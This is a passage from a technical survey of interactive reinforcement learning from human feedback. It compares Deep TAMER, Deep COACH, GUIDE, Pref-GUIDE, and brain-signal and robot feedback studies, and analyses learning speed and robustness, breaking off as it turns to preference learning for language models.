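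In Deep TAMER, the encoder $f$ turns the two screens into 100 numbers. A small network $z$ predicts the feedback from them, so TAMER's weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$ becomes

$$\hat H(s,a) = z(f(s), a)$$

Feedback adjusts only $z$, which has two layers of 16 units, one output per action and roughly 2,000 parameters. Similarly, feedback in Deep COACH adjusts only two small layers of the policy, between the encoder and the action probabilities.

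The encoder may keep details that help to rebuild the image rather than those that matter for the task. A ball that covers 16 of a screen's 25,600 pixels hardly affects the reconstruction error, and if the encoder leaves it out, feedback cannot restore it. Random play may also never reach the situations that a skilled agent has to handle.

### Using each signal many times

TAMER learns from each step once, whereas Deep TAMER keeps every signal in a feedback replay buffer, together with the steps it might refer to. It updates $\hat H$ as soon as a new signal arrives, so that the trainer sees an effect, and also updates it every 10 steps on a random sample from the buffer. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, so 100 steps contained about 4 updates from new feedback and 10 from stored feedback.

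This weakens one of TAMER's ways of handling changes in a trainer's standards, in which recent feedback gradually overrides old feedback. The buffer has no size limit, so if a trainer gives feedback at a steady rate for 15 minutes, a third of the signals in it at the end come from the first five minutes. The agent keeps learning from them even if the trainer has since become stricter.

Deep COACH stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending at a step to which the trainer responded. It updates at every step, whether or not the trainer has just given feedback. For each update, it draws 16 windows, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies the trace by that window's feedback and averages the results.

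### Importance weights for delays and for old policies

Both methods use importance weights, but for different purposes. In Deep TAMER they handle the trainer's delay. The weight $w$ of a step is the probability that the feedback refers to it, just like the credit in TAMER, but it enters the loss differently:

$$\ell = w\,\bigl[\hat H(s,a) - h\bigr]^2$$

Suppose a "+1" is equally likely to refer to either of two steps, for which the model predicts 2 and 0. The original TAMER compares the feedback with the weighted average of the predictions, which is also 1, so it changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares the feedback with each prediction separately, so it moves both predictions towards 1.

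The delay distribution mattered in Bowling because trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the relevant action. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit for each piece of feedback evenly over actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. In a small comparison, this worked better than a curve from the original TAMER work that peaks within the first half-second. The curve gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, compared with 53% under the even spread.

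In Deep COACH, the weights correct for changes in the policy since the agent took the action. Each step enters the trace as

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(s,a)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{now}}(s,a)$$

The gradient of the logarithm equals $\nabla_\theta\pi/\pi$, so the only new part is the ratio. If an action had a probability of 0.4 when the agent took it and has one of 0.1 now, the old step counts a quarter as much. The formula assumes that the agent samples its actions from these probabilities. Despite this mismatch, Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because trainers find a constantly changing mixture of actions hard to judge.

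The ratio corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but not for changes in the feedback that action deserves. This makes replay a poor fit for COACH, which treats feedback as dependent on the agent's current policy. In the earlier example, the dog was praised for the middle of its three actions when it favoured the worst one, and punished for it when it favoured the best. The middle action has a probability of 1% in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the buffer replays the old praise at full strength, even though the action now deserves punishment.

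### Keeping the policy undecided

Deep COACH also adds a term to every update that raises the policy's entropy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)$$

which is highest when all actions are equally probable. The aim is an agent that responds visibly to a few signals. With the two-action policy and learning rate from the COACH example, an agent that takes the wrong action with probability 0.95 needs more than 20 punishments before it prefers the other one. At 0.55, a single punishment is enough. In Minecraft, a version of COACH without the new remedies sometimes repeated one action and no amount of feedback could change it.

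Unlike the original COACH, Deep COACH keeps changing its policy while the trainer is silent, because it continues to replay past feedback and its entropy term pushes the policy towards more random actions at every step. A trainer who is satisfied with the policy should therefore switch learning off before leaving.

### Bowling and Minecraft

Nine people trained the Bowling agent. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert human player after 15. Six trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did, and the other three with one about as good. Published deep reinforcement learning agents had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

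Bowling suits this kind of teaching unusually well because each throw involves only a few decisions, the result appears within seconds, and a person can tell a good throw from a bad one without being able to make one. Nine more people trained ordinary TAMER agents on the same screens, and these agents learned nothing useful. A weighted sum of raw pixels is therefore not enough, but Deep TAMER changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much the autoencoder or the buffer contributed.

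The Minecraft agent could move forward, turn left or turn right in a 10-by-10 room. In one task it had to reach a gold block in the centre, and in the other it had to patrol the walls clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task within 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it patrolled with frequent stops and in some runs permanently forgot the behaviour. Deep COACH also had lapses after unlucky samples from its buffer, but it nearly always recovered.

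The only trainers were two of the paper's authors, and there were five runs of the first task and three of the second. They had also tuned the settings informally over a long period, so the results show that the method can work but are little evidence of how it would perform with ordinary users. The trainers' feedback diminished as the agent improved, as COACH assumes, but they knew about that assumption.

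### GUIDE: a rating at every step

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, replaced the buttons with a scale. The trainer moves a mouse up and down over a window, and its position gives a rating between −1 and 1 at every decision the agent makes. Silence disappears as a category, because the mouse is always somewhere on the scale. The agent then does what the early systems did and treats the rating $f_t$ as reward, in addition to the task reward:

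$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + f_t$$

It uses DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, to maximise the discounted sum with a discount factor of 0.99. To allow for reaction time, it assigns each rating to what the agent was doing one second earlier, or two seconds earlier in Bowling. The researchers chose these delays by trying the tasks themselves.

They tested GUIDE on three games that the agent sees as images:

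- a version of Bowling in which one action sets the ball's starting position and when and how it curves;
- Find Treasure, where the agent searches a maze it can only partly see;
- Hide-and-Seek, where it chases a second, programmed player through a maze.

In both mazes, the agent gets +10 for success and −1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds.

Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm took part, far more than in most earlier studies of live feedback. They rated the agent for 10 minutes per game, and the agent then trained for another 10 without their feedback. Ji and Chen, who reuse the data, report 5 minutes for Bowling. In Bowling, all methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG with the task reward alone, and it reached DDPG's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE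 also beat a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions by up to 40 percentage points.

The trainers mattered a great deal. Before the experiment, they took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and rotating shapes in the mind. The 15 with the best results trained better agents, and mental rotation and a related shape-fitting test were the best predictors. (The strength of the overall relationship is unclear, since the correlation in the paper is larger than 1, which is impossible.)

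While the trainer is present, a second network learns to predict their ratings from the state and action. Its predictions replace the ratings once the trainer leaves. This simulated trainer is much like TAMER's $\hat H$, except that the agent adds up its outputs over time instead of choosing the action with the highest output. Zhang and colleagues show examples of the network giving sensible ratings to behaviour it had not seen. But they don't compare this setup with a GUIDE agent that continues on the task reward alone after the first 10 minutes, so it's hard to tell how much the simulated trainer adds.

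### Why ratings work as reward here

GUIDE's discount factor is far above the level at which the dog in the corridor began to walk back and forth for praise. The task reward is the most likely reason that this didn't ruin the results. In the mazes, each step gives a reward of -1 and finishing gives 10. No rating exceeds 1, so if the two signals are added at these scales, an agent that wanders gets at most 0 per step, even with constant praise.

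The same change would make the dog go to the goal instead of walking back and forth for praise. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the trainer adds +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, and reaching the goal adds 10. A step forward then nets 0 and a step back −1. At a discount factor of 0.95, walking forward and back forever returns −9.74, compared with +10.26 from praise alone. Going straight to the goal returns 9.5.

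Praise can still weaken an agent's incentive to finish quickly. Without praise, the agent loses about 10 points by taking ten extra steps, but with full praise for each step it loses only about 1, because discounting reduces the final reward from 10 to about 9. The trainer can see that the agent is taking too long, though, and move the mouse down. The problem hardly arises in Bowling, since each action is a complete throw and the agent can't undo its progress to earn praise for it again.

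GUIDE shows that ratings can serve as reward when a well-chosen task reward limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it without a task reward, so it doesn't refute the earlier warnings. Its lead over Deep TAMER may have little to do with whether a rating is better treated as a reward or as an action value, because Deep TAMER learned only from the ratings, while GUIDE also had the task reward. A fairer comparison would have been with Deep TAMER combined with the task reward through action biasing.

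### Pref-GUIDE: comparisons within five seconds

The simulated trainer in GUIDE has to fit ratings from the whole session, even if the person's standards shift in that time. Suppose a trainer in Find Treasure gives these ratings early and late in the session:

| Behaviour | Early rating | Late rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Wandering | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
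| Heading for the treasure | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A network fitted to the ratings themselves learns roughly the average rating for each behavior, so it ranks standing still above wandering, although the trainer never preferred standing still. Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen's method, compares only ratings given within the same few seconds. Comparisons of early ratings place wandering above standing still, and comparisons of late ratings place heading for the treasure above wandering, which together give the correct order.

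The method takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair it marks the behaviour with the higher rating as preferred, or calls it a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range. A reward model $r$ then learns to predict these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of pairwise choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

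If the model scores $A$ one point higher than $B$, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the trainer prefers $A$. Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 ratings. If the window moves forward one rating at a time, these ratings yield nearly 11,000 different pairs, but neighbouring pairs overlap so much that they contain far less independent information than the same number of non-overlapping pairs would.

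Converting ratings into preferences discards their absolute level. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but an agent that collects 5 extra points per step has a reason to avoid ending the episode. A designer who uses such a model as reward therefore has to choose the zero point carefully.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one reward model for each of the 50 evaluators and has all the models vote on every pair. If 40 of them score $A$ higher, the label becomes 0.8 instead of 1. The method then trains a new model on these labels.

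Ji and Chen recruited nobody for this. They started from the agents and ratings that GUIDE had produced at the moment the trainers left, and continued training for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes. The results depended on whose feedback they used:

- With the 15 trainers who had the best test results, the single-person version beat GUIDE in all three games.
- With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure.
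- Voting did best in every condition, and in both mazes it even beat a detailed reward function written by experts.

Removing either the five-second window or the allowance for ties made the single-person version perform worse, which supports the explanation based on shifting standards. Voting succeeded partly because it used more feedback, since each voting agent learned from 50 people and each GUIDE agent from one. But a single model trained on everyone's comparisons used the same data as voting and did worse in both mazes. However, collecting 10 minutes of feedback from each of 50 people takes more than eight hours per maze, and an expert might write a good reward function in less time.

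Liu, Wu and colleagues turned scores into comparisons slightly before Pref-GUIDE did. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), they had a teacher score complete episodes from 0 to 10 and made the label softer when two scores were close. A one-point gap gives a label of 0.94 and a five-point gap gives 0.99. Most of their tests used a program as the teacher, which is a weakness if real people are less consistent. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants were less consistent than simulated raters, often giving different ratings to stretches of behaviour with similar task rewards. Some of that variation may be noise, and some may reflect opinions that the task reward doesn't capture.

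### Robots, and models in place of the trainer

Work with physical robots is still at an early stage. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found only 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that trained a robot with real people's feedback and measured how the people and the robot affected each other. Most had fewer than 25 participants. They also ran a virtual-reality experiment in which people judged how a robot moved around them. Voluntary feedback matched how safe people felt more closely than feedback prompted by the system. The experiment didn't cover constant rating, which GUIDE uses.

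A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can score a robot's behaviour in place of a person, who would get tired. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) tested such models on recordings of real robots and found that none was good across all tasks. They then trained their own model on robot data. A real robot that learned from this model's scores did better than one that learned from the scores of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse than one that learned from a person's rewards. The study dates from January 2026, and newer general models may well do better.

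*Large Reward Models* (2026) measured what a poor evaluator can do. The robots first learned four tasks by imitating demonstrations. In two further versions, a model's estimate of how much progress each step made determined how strongly the robot imitated that step. One version used Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, as it came, and the other a model trained specially for scoring. The table gives successes in 60 attempts per task:

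| Task | Plain imitation | Scores from Qwen3-VL | Scores from the specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Put a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Take a tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |
| Total of 240 | 82 | 114 | 157 |

The general model's clear improvement in total successes came entirely from the tissue task. On the other three tasks combined, its scores reduced successes from 77 to 57. A designer who checks an automatic evaluator on only one task could easily overestimate or underestimate it. Using scores this way at least rules out praise loops, because the robot can only imitate recorded steps more or less strongly and never seeks out high scores.

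### Feedback from faces and brain signals

Pressing buttons takes effort, and some people can't do it. The robot car trained by facial expressions was one attempt to collect feedback without deliberate signals, and other systems use gestures. Feedback from brain signals requires no movement. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. A decoder turns the recording into a probability $p$ that the person has just seen an error.

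Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, added $1-p$ to the task reward of a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none when it received only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, and 54% with a detailed hand-written reward. The arm learned from a fairly unreliable decoder, which was right in roughly 70% to 90% of cases for most people.

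In a follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used $\alpha(0.5-p)$ instead, where the weight $\alpha$ sets the influence of the brain signal:

| Weight $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

At the highest weight, the arm had the lowest success rate and the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that amplified noise made it overly cautious. A milder form of the praise problem could also contribute to this caution. If the decoder estimates a 0.2 probability of error while the arm hovers safely in place, the arm receives a reward of $0.3\alpha$ at every step for doing nothing. However, results varied so much between runs that the table is better evidence for a moderate weight than for any explanation.

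Both studies replayed brain recordings of the same 12 people, made in an earlier experiment while they watched a different robot instead of the simulated arm. The results therefore show that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that people watching the arm would have produced it.

Another technique uses infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better but lags by five to seven seconds, longer than any delay in Bowling. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled agents in three tasks. They measured their classifiers by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The average was 67% for telling good performance from poor and 46% for telling three levels apart. A small sample of the person's own data improved these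 scores by 17% and 41%, so a practical system would probably need calibration for each user.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used such recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm. The signal helped most when they used it to adjust the action values from which the robot learned. It helped a little when they used it to choose which experiences the robot replayed more often, and hardly at all when they added it to the reward. Knox and Stone also found that adding human feedback to a task reward worked poorly, but they advised against altering the action values as well. The gain shrank when Santaniello, Brower and colleagues added noise to the decoder, which suggests that the gain came from the signal. But the decoder was trained on labels based on what a near-optimal policy would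 do, so its output reflects how good the robot's action was by that standard, and a person who wanted the robot to do something else would have no way to express that.

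## How the methods compare on learning speed and robustness

Most of the experiments so far gave an algorithm the kind of feedback it was built for. The simulated trainers for SABL followed SABL's own model of a trainer, and the person who taught the TurtleBot deliberately praised it less as it improved, as COACH assumes. An ordinary user doesn't know which algorithm is running, so a more useful test is how much worse each algorithm performs when the trainer's feedback doesn't mean what the algorithm assumes.

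### Three learners, three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues tested such mismatches in a simulated grid of eight by five cells. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the corner at the other end of the same edge, but the six cells between them are off limits. The shortest safe route takes nine steps. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- *Task* feedback was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
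- *Action* feedback was the same, plus +1 whenever the action matched an optimal policy. It is close to a correctness signal.
- *Improvement* feedback was the advantage of the action over the learner's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal, stopping any episode after 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER (simplified) | COACH |
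|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Action | Walked in loops | Slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very bad at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best of the three |

Each learner did best with the type of feedback that matched it. Under action feedback, Q-learning again got stuck in a loop, stepping forward and back to collect praise. At its discount factor of 0.99, repeating this loop forever returns about 50, while the safe route returns about 12.

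COACH had trouble learning from task feedback because its trace parameter λ was 0, so the +5 at the goal strengthened only the last step. In a follow-up run with λ = 0.9, it learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH learns robustly from several feedback strategies. It did in this grid, but they changed λ to suit the feedback, and λ strongly affects how well COACH learns.

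### How a long trace turns judgements into rewards

Shah and colleagues wanted a single algorithm that works with one-step reward, a correctness signal or the advantage, since a designer can't know which of them a trainer will give. Their E-COACH (episodic COACH) differs from COACH in two ways. It never fades the trace within an episode, which amounts to λ = 1, and it multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

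$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi(s_t,a_t)} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f_t\, e$$

Adding up the updates over an episode gives the total credit for the action at step $t$. Leaving reaction time aside, the two algorithms compare like this:

$$\text{E-COACH:}\quad \gamma^t\bigl(f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\bigr)$$

$$\text{COACH:}\quad f_t + \lambda f_{t+1} + \lambda^2 f_{t+2} + \dots$$

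If the feedback is one-step reward, the bracket in the first line equals the action value on average, so E-COACH follows the same gradient as REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for learning from rewards. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges, at worst to a local optimum or a saddle point (a policy where the gradient is zero but some small change would still improve it).

If the feedback is the advantage, the terms after the first average to 0, because the advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's average. For example, the untrained dog in the middle of the corridor takes each action half the time, and the two advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. Only the first term, which judges the action itself, remains, so the same algorithm also converges with this feedback.

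Shah and colleagues argue that the original COACH goes wrong because it behaves as if the discount factor $\gamma$ were 1. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns 4 and then 10, or right, which earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is the better choice only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, left is worth 7 and right is worth 10, but an agent that ignores the discount factor values left at 14 and chooses it.

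The formula for COACH suggests a smaller problem, which is that it lacks the factor $\gamma^t$. This makes no difference in an example with one decision. COACH does discount later feedback by λ, so it behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1 only when λ is 1. With λ = 0.3, it would also credit left with 7 and go right.

λ largely determines how COACH treats feedback. When λ is 0, COACH treats each signal as a judgement of one action, but as λ nears 1 it treats signals as rewards to accumulate, and the praise loop returns. In the grid of MacGlashan and colleagues, an agent next to the goal can enter it for +5 or keep stepping away and back for action feedback of +1 each time. Looping is worth 4.74 with λ = 0.9, so entering the goal is slightly better. With λ = 0.95, the ordinary setting on the TurtleBot, looping is worth 9.74 and becomes the better option.

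### A proof that needs the praise to continue

E-COACH fixes λ at 1, so it should be vulnerable to loops whenever $\gamma$ is high. But Shah and colleagues also prove that it converges to the target policy under a correctness signal.

Their proof treats the signal as a reward function. An agent that always follows the target policy earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

and any wrong action replaces one of the 1s with a 0. The target policy therefore has the highest return. A separate theorem then covers the original task. If every policy that is best for the feedback is also best for the task, an agent close to the first is close to the second.

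The sum holds only if the 1s never end, as in a patrol or a task where the trainer keeps approving after the agent reaches the goal. If the episode ends at the goal after $n$ correct steps, the target policy earns only $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$.

Consider a 10-by-10 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, 18 steps apart, and a discount of 0.95. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 12.06. Taking the first 17 steps and then stepping away from the goal and back forever gives 15.71, because every step back towards the goal counts as "correct". The policy that maximises return from the feedback therefore never reaches the goal, so the condition of the second theorem fails. As in the corridor, this happens at any discount above about 0.618 if the agent can undo a step.

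The designer can repair the proof by subtracting 1 from every signal, and the trainer can still give the same signals. A correct action then gives 0 and a wrong one −1, so the target policy has a return of 0 whether or not the episode ends, and every mistake makes the return negative.

Shah and colleagues also ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes each and a limit of 1,000 steps. They report that E-COACH and Q-learning maximised reward under all three kinds of feedback. This conflicts with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that Q-learning with a correctness signal led the agent to walk in loops. Either a low discount factor or a goal that kept giving reward would explain the difference, but Shah and colleagues give neither detail for this experiment. If the plotted reward is the feedback itself, an agent walking in loops would also score well.

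### TAMER and a signal that keeps moving

Both papers found that TAMER struggled with advantage feedback, although they seem to disagree about this as well. Shah and colleagues say that TAMER did well with it in the experiments of MacGlashan and colleagues, but the published 2017 results are mixed. The median run drew roughly level with COACH after about ten episodes, while 29% of the runs timed out in all 100 episodes. The median curve doesn't show those failures, so a reader who looked only at the curve could take the result for a success.

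In theory, Shah and colleagues expect TAMER to cope if it can learn the changing signal, because they take the action with the highest advantage to be always optimal. But that action is the best next step given how the agent behaves afterwards, which isn't always the optimal one. If a dog in the corridor always steps back, in the middle as well as at the start, then stepping forward from the start gains it nothing, and both actions there have an advantage of 0. The optimal action has the higher advantage only after the dog has improved in the middle.

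Something similar may have caused the failed runs. If an agent nearly always takes the same action in a given state, that action's advantage is close to 0, even if the action is bad. An agent that has settled into walking in a circle therefore gets almost no feedback for any step of the circle. COACH picks actions at random, using probabilities that change slowly, so it is less likely to settle too early.

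The simulation may also not have tested real TAMER, which moves its prediction towards each signal. The rule printed in the 2017 comparison instead adds a fifth of each signal to a running total. Mild praise always raises that total, whereas in real TAMER it lowers any prediction that was higher than the praise. If the simulation used the printed rule, it can't show the unlearning observed on the TurtleBot, and real TAMER might have done better or worse.

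### Wrong signals

Trainers also press the wrong button or misjudge an action. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested how well Deep COACH learns despite such errors in three simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. A scripted teacher gave +1 when the agent chose the same action as an expert policy and −1 otherwise. This feedback signals whether the action was correct rather than its advantage, so Deep COACH can evidently also learn from feedback other than the kind it was designed for.

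They then flipped up to 40% of the signals at random. In the pole task, Deep COACH still learned at a 40% error rate with unlimited feedback, but its performance deteriorated when the number of signals was limited. By a rough calculation, a correct action gets an average signal of +0.8 at an error rate of 10%, and two or three signals are enough to put that average two standard errors above 0. At 40%, the average is only +0.2, and it takes 96 signals. A person who gives about 1,000 signals in a quarter of an hour, as in Bowling, can't give 96 for each thing the agent has to learn.

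One remedy is a classifier that learns to recognize correct feedback, then drops the signals it rates least likely to be correct or, in some cases, flips them. With it, the agent learned even when up to 40% of the signals were wrong. But the classifier needs a small set of signals known to be correct, and the method must be given the error rate. Advise did almost no harm with 45% of its labels wrong when it was given their reliability. The errors were independent in both sets of tests, so neither result covers a trainer who keeps making the same mistake.

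### Good or bad, or a score out of ten

Designers have mostly used binary feedback because they think people rate too inconsistently on a scale. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* by showing 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second 100 clips were the same as the first 100.

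| Type of feedback | Share of clips rated the same way twice |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

Someone who picked numbers at random would meet the two-point tolerance 40% of the time, while someone who chose between two buttons at random would agree with themselves 50% of the time. Relative to these chance rates, the scale is no worse than the buttons. Both groups took just under half an hour, with the scale group taking slightly longer.

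Standards shifted in both groups, although the robot behaved identically in both halves. After a correction for multiple tests, 15 of the 45 people with two buttons and 27 of the 45 with the scale gave significantly different feedback in the second half. More than half of all participants became more generous. COACH can't account for this drift, because it treats changes in feedback as the result of changes in the agent.

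Yu and colleagues also calculated how closely the feedback tracked the quantity that each family assumes, using normalised action values for TAMER, the rank of the action for Advise and the advantage for COACH. Feedback from two buttons and from the scale tracked all three about equally well. The test compared the two types of feedback, not the three quantities, so it doesn't show which family's assumption about human feedback is correct. The clips couldn't have shown this either, because the robot's policy was fixed, and under a fixed policy the three quantities rank the actions within any one state in the same order.

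When Yu and colleagues trained TAMER on the collected feedback, raw scores worked slightly worse than good or bad labels, but scores processed by a filter called STEADY worked better than both. STEADY splits each person's scores into a high group and a low group, keeping the two as far apart as it can, and treats the high group as praise and the low group as punishment. A 7 from someone who usually gives 9s can therefore count as criticism. The filter also gives more weight to scores far from the other group. On the real robot, agents trained with STEADY earned 4.2 points more than those trained on labels and 5.1 more than those trained on raw scores, on a scale from −50 to 14. Each group had 45 agents, one per participant, which makes this one of the better-supported results on signal size.

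Even consistent people may not be equally good for an algorithm. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 while it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. A wrong choice can be nearly right because it contains two of the three correct cards, or because entirely wrong cards satisfy the rules in most respects. Nine people's scores depended only on how many cards were correct, seven people's only on how closely the cards satisfied the rules, and 20 people's on both.

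Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores and used it to label data for a learning algorithm, rather than having the robot learn during the game. Some of these reasonable strategies trained a significantly better model than others. Familiarity with machine learning or with the game didn't predict whose strategy would work. A trainer therefore has no easy way to know how to grade a near miss, yet algorithms that predict scores, such as TAMER, depend on those grades.

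### How much of this is proof

The table shows how each method handles five ways a trainer can depart from what a designer would like. It includes the deep version of a method when nobody has tested the original.

| Problem | TAMER | SABL and I-SABL | Advise | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signals | No controlled test | Learned with 20% errors (simulation) | Almost no harm from 45% errors at a known rate (simulation) | Learned with 40% errors if feedback was unlimited (simulation) |
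| Silence | Ignoring it or counting it as 0 worked about equally well (user study, simplified learner) | Learning from it raised full success from 23% to 50% (user study) | Learned faster when silence counted as "good" (user study) | No change to the policy (proof, from the update rule) |
| Delay | A window that fitted the task beat a much shorter one (small user study) | No test, as the task left time to respond | No test with late labels | Worked on one robot (user study with one trainer, an author) |
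| Changing standards | 29% of runs failed with advantage feedback (simulation, simplified learner) | No test, though the model assumes fixed habits | No test, though old labels keep their full weight | Converges to a local optimum if feedback is the advantage (proof) |
| Size of the signal | Filtered scores beat good or bad labels (user study) | Ignores it by design | Ignores it by design | Convergence covers feedback of the right relative size (proof) |

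Only COACH has proofs, and its convergence results assume that people report something like an advantage, for which the evidence is weak. Most of the simulations also assume the feedback model they are testing, because the simulated trainer follows it, so they can reveal faults in the algorithm but not in the model. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* warns that work based only on simulated feedback may produce models that fail with real people, whose feedback is inconsistent and biased.

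The user studies also have problems. In the TurtleBot, Nexi and Minecraft experiments, the papers' own authors did the teaching. Many people dropped out of the first SABL study, and they may well have been the ones the algorithms suited least. Baselines are often stand-ins, such as the simplified numeric learners in that study. In 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* said it was still unclear how COACH compared with the actor-critic version of TAMER or with TAMER plus a task reward.

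Studies that run all three families with the same people are very scarce, if any exist. The closest recent work gives the same feedback to algorithms that read it differently. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, started from recorded demonstrations, some good and some flawed, which an agent learned to imitate. In a navigation task, one person watched the flawed recordings and marked behaviour as good or bad, and the agent used the marks in one of three ways:

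- as a correction to its policy, which is the method that Poole and Lee propose;
- as reward;
- as a score for deciding which of two stretches of behaviour was better.

The correction applies directly to the agent's action probabilities. Suppose the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the method's strength is set to 2. Labelling the first action "bad" halves its probability, and rescaling then makes all three 0.33. Labelling it "good" halves the other two instead, and rescaling raises the first to 0.67. Training moves the policy towards these targets while it also keeps imitating the recordings.

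Poole and Lee report that the correction did better than the other two uses. Adding it to four existing imitation methods cut undesired behaviour, such as entering hazards that the agent couldn't see, by up to 98%. This is modest evidence for reading feedback as information about the policy. One person gave all the human feedback, and a program generated the feedback for the three other tasks. The three uses also ran on different underlying algorithms, which may account for some of the difference in results. Nobody watched the agent learn, so the study didn't test how the methods handle standards that change as the agent improves.

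### Which speed claims survive

The studies measure learning speed in different units. The TAMER papers use games and episodes, the SABL papers use steps, and GUIDE uses minutes. A method that needs few games may still need a person's full attention in each one, so results from different papers can't be used to rank the methods.

The best-supported claim is that TAMER produces a usable agent within a few attempts. The evidence comes from two tasks, with trainers from inside and outside computer science, but it covers only early performance.

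Learning from silence also seems to help with people who praise good actions and give no feedback on mistakes, since I-SABL and SABL differ in little else. SABL's lead over numeric learners, 53% against 17% and 19%, is larger but harder to interpret.

Labels from ordinary players sped up learning for an Advise agent in Pac-Man, though only on two small boards. The evidence that Advise beats other ways of combining labels with a task reward comes only from simulated trainers. The comparison of GUIDE with Deep TAMER used the largest group of trainers, 50, and Zhang and colleagues found that more of them reached a given score with GUIDE in both mazes. But GUIDE also learned from the task reward, unlike Deep TAMER.

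COACH learned faster than TAMER in a simulation that supplied exact advantages, but TAMER was slightly faster when the same simulation supplied action feedback, so COACH is not faster in general. COACH also learned quickly on the TurtleBot, but nobody has yet published the same test with trainers who didn't know how the algorithm worked.

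## The same question in preference learning and user ratings of language models

Chatbot developers also have to decide what human feedback means, but they usually have much less contact with the people who give it. In this setting, the agent is a language model, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is usually a whole answer.

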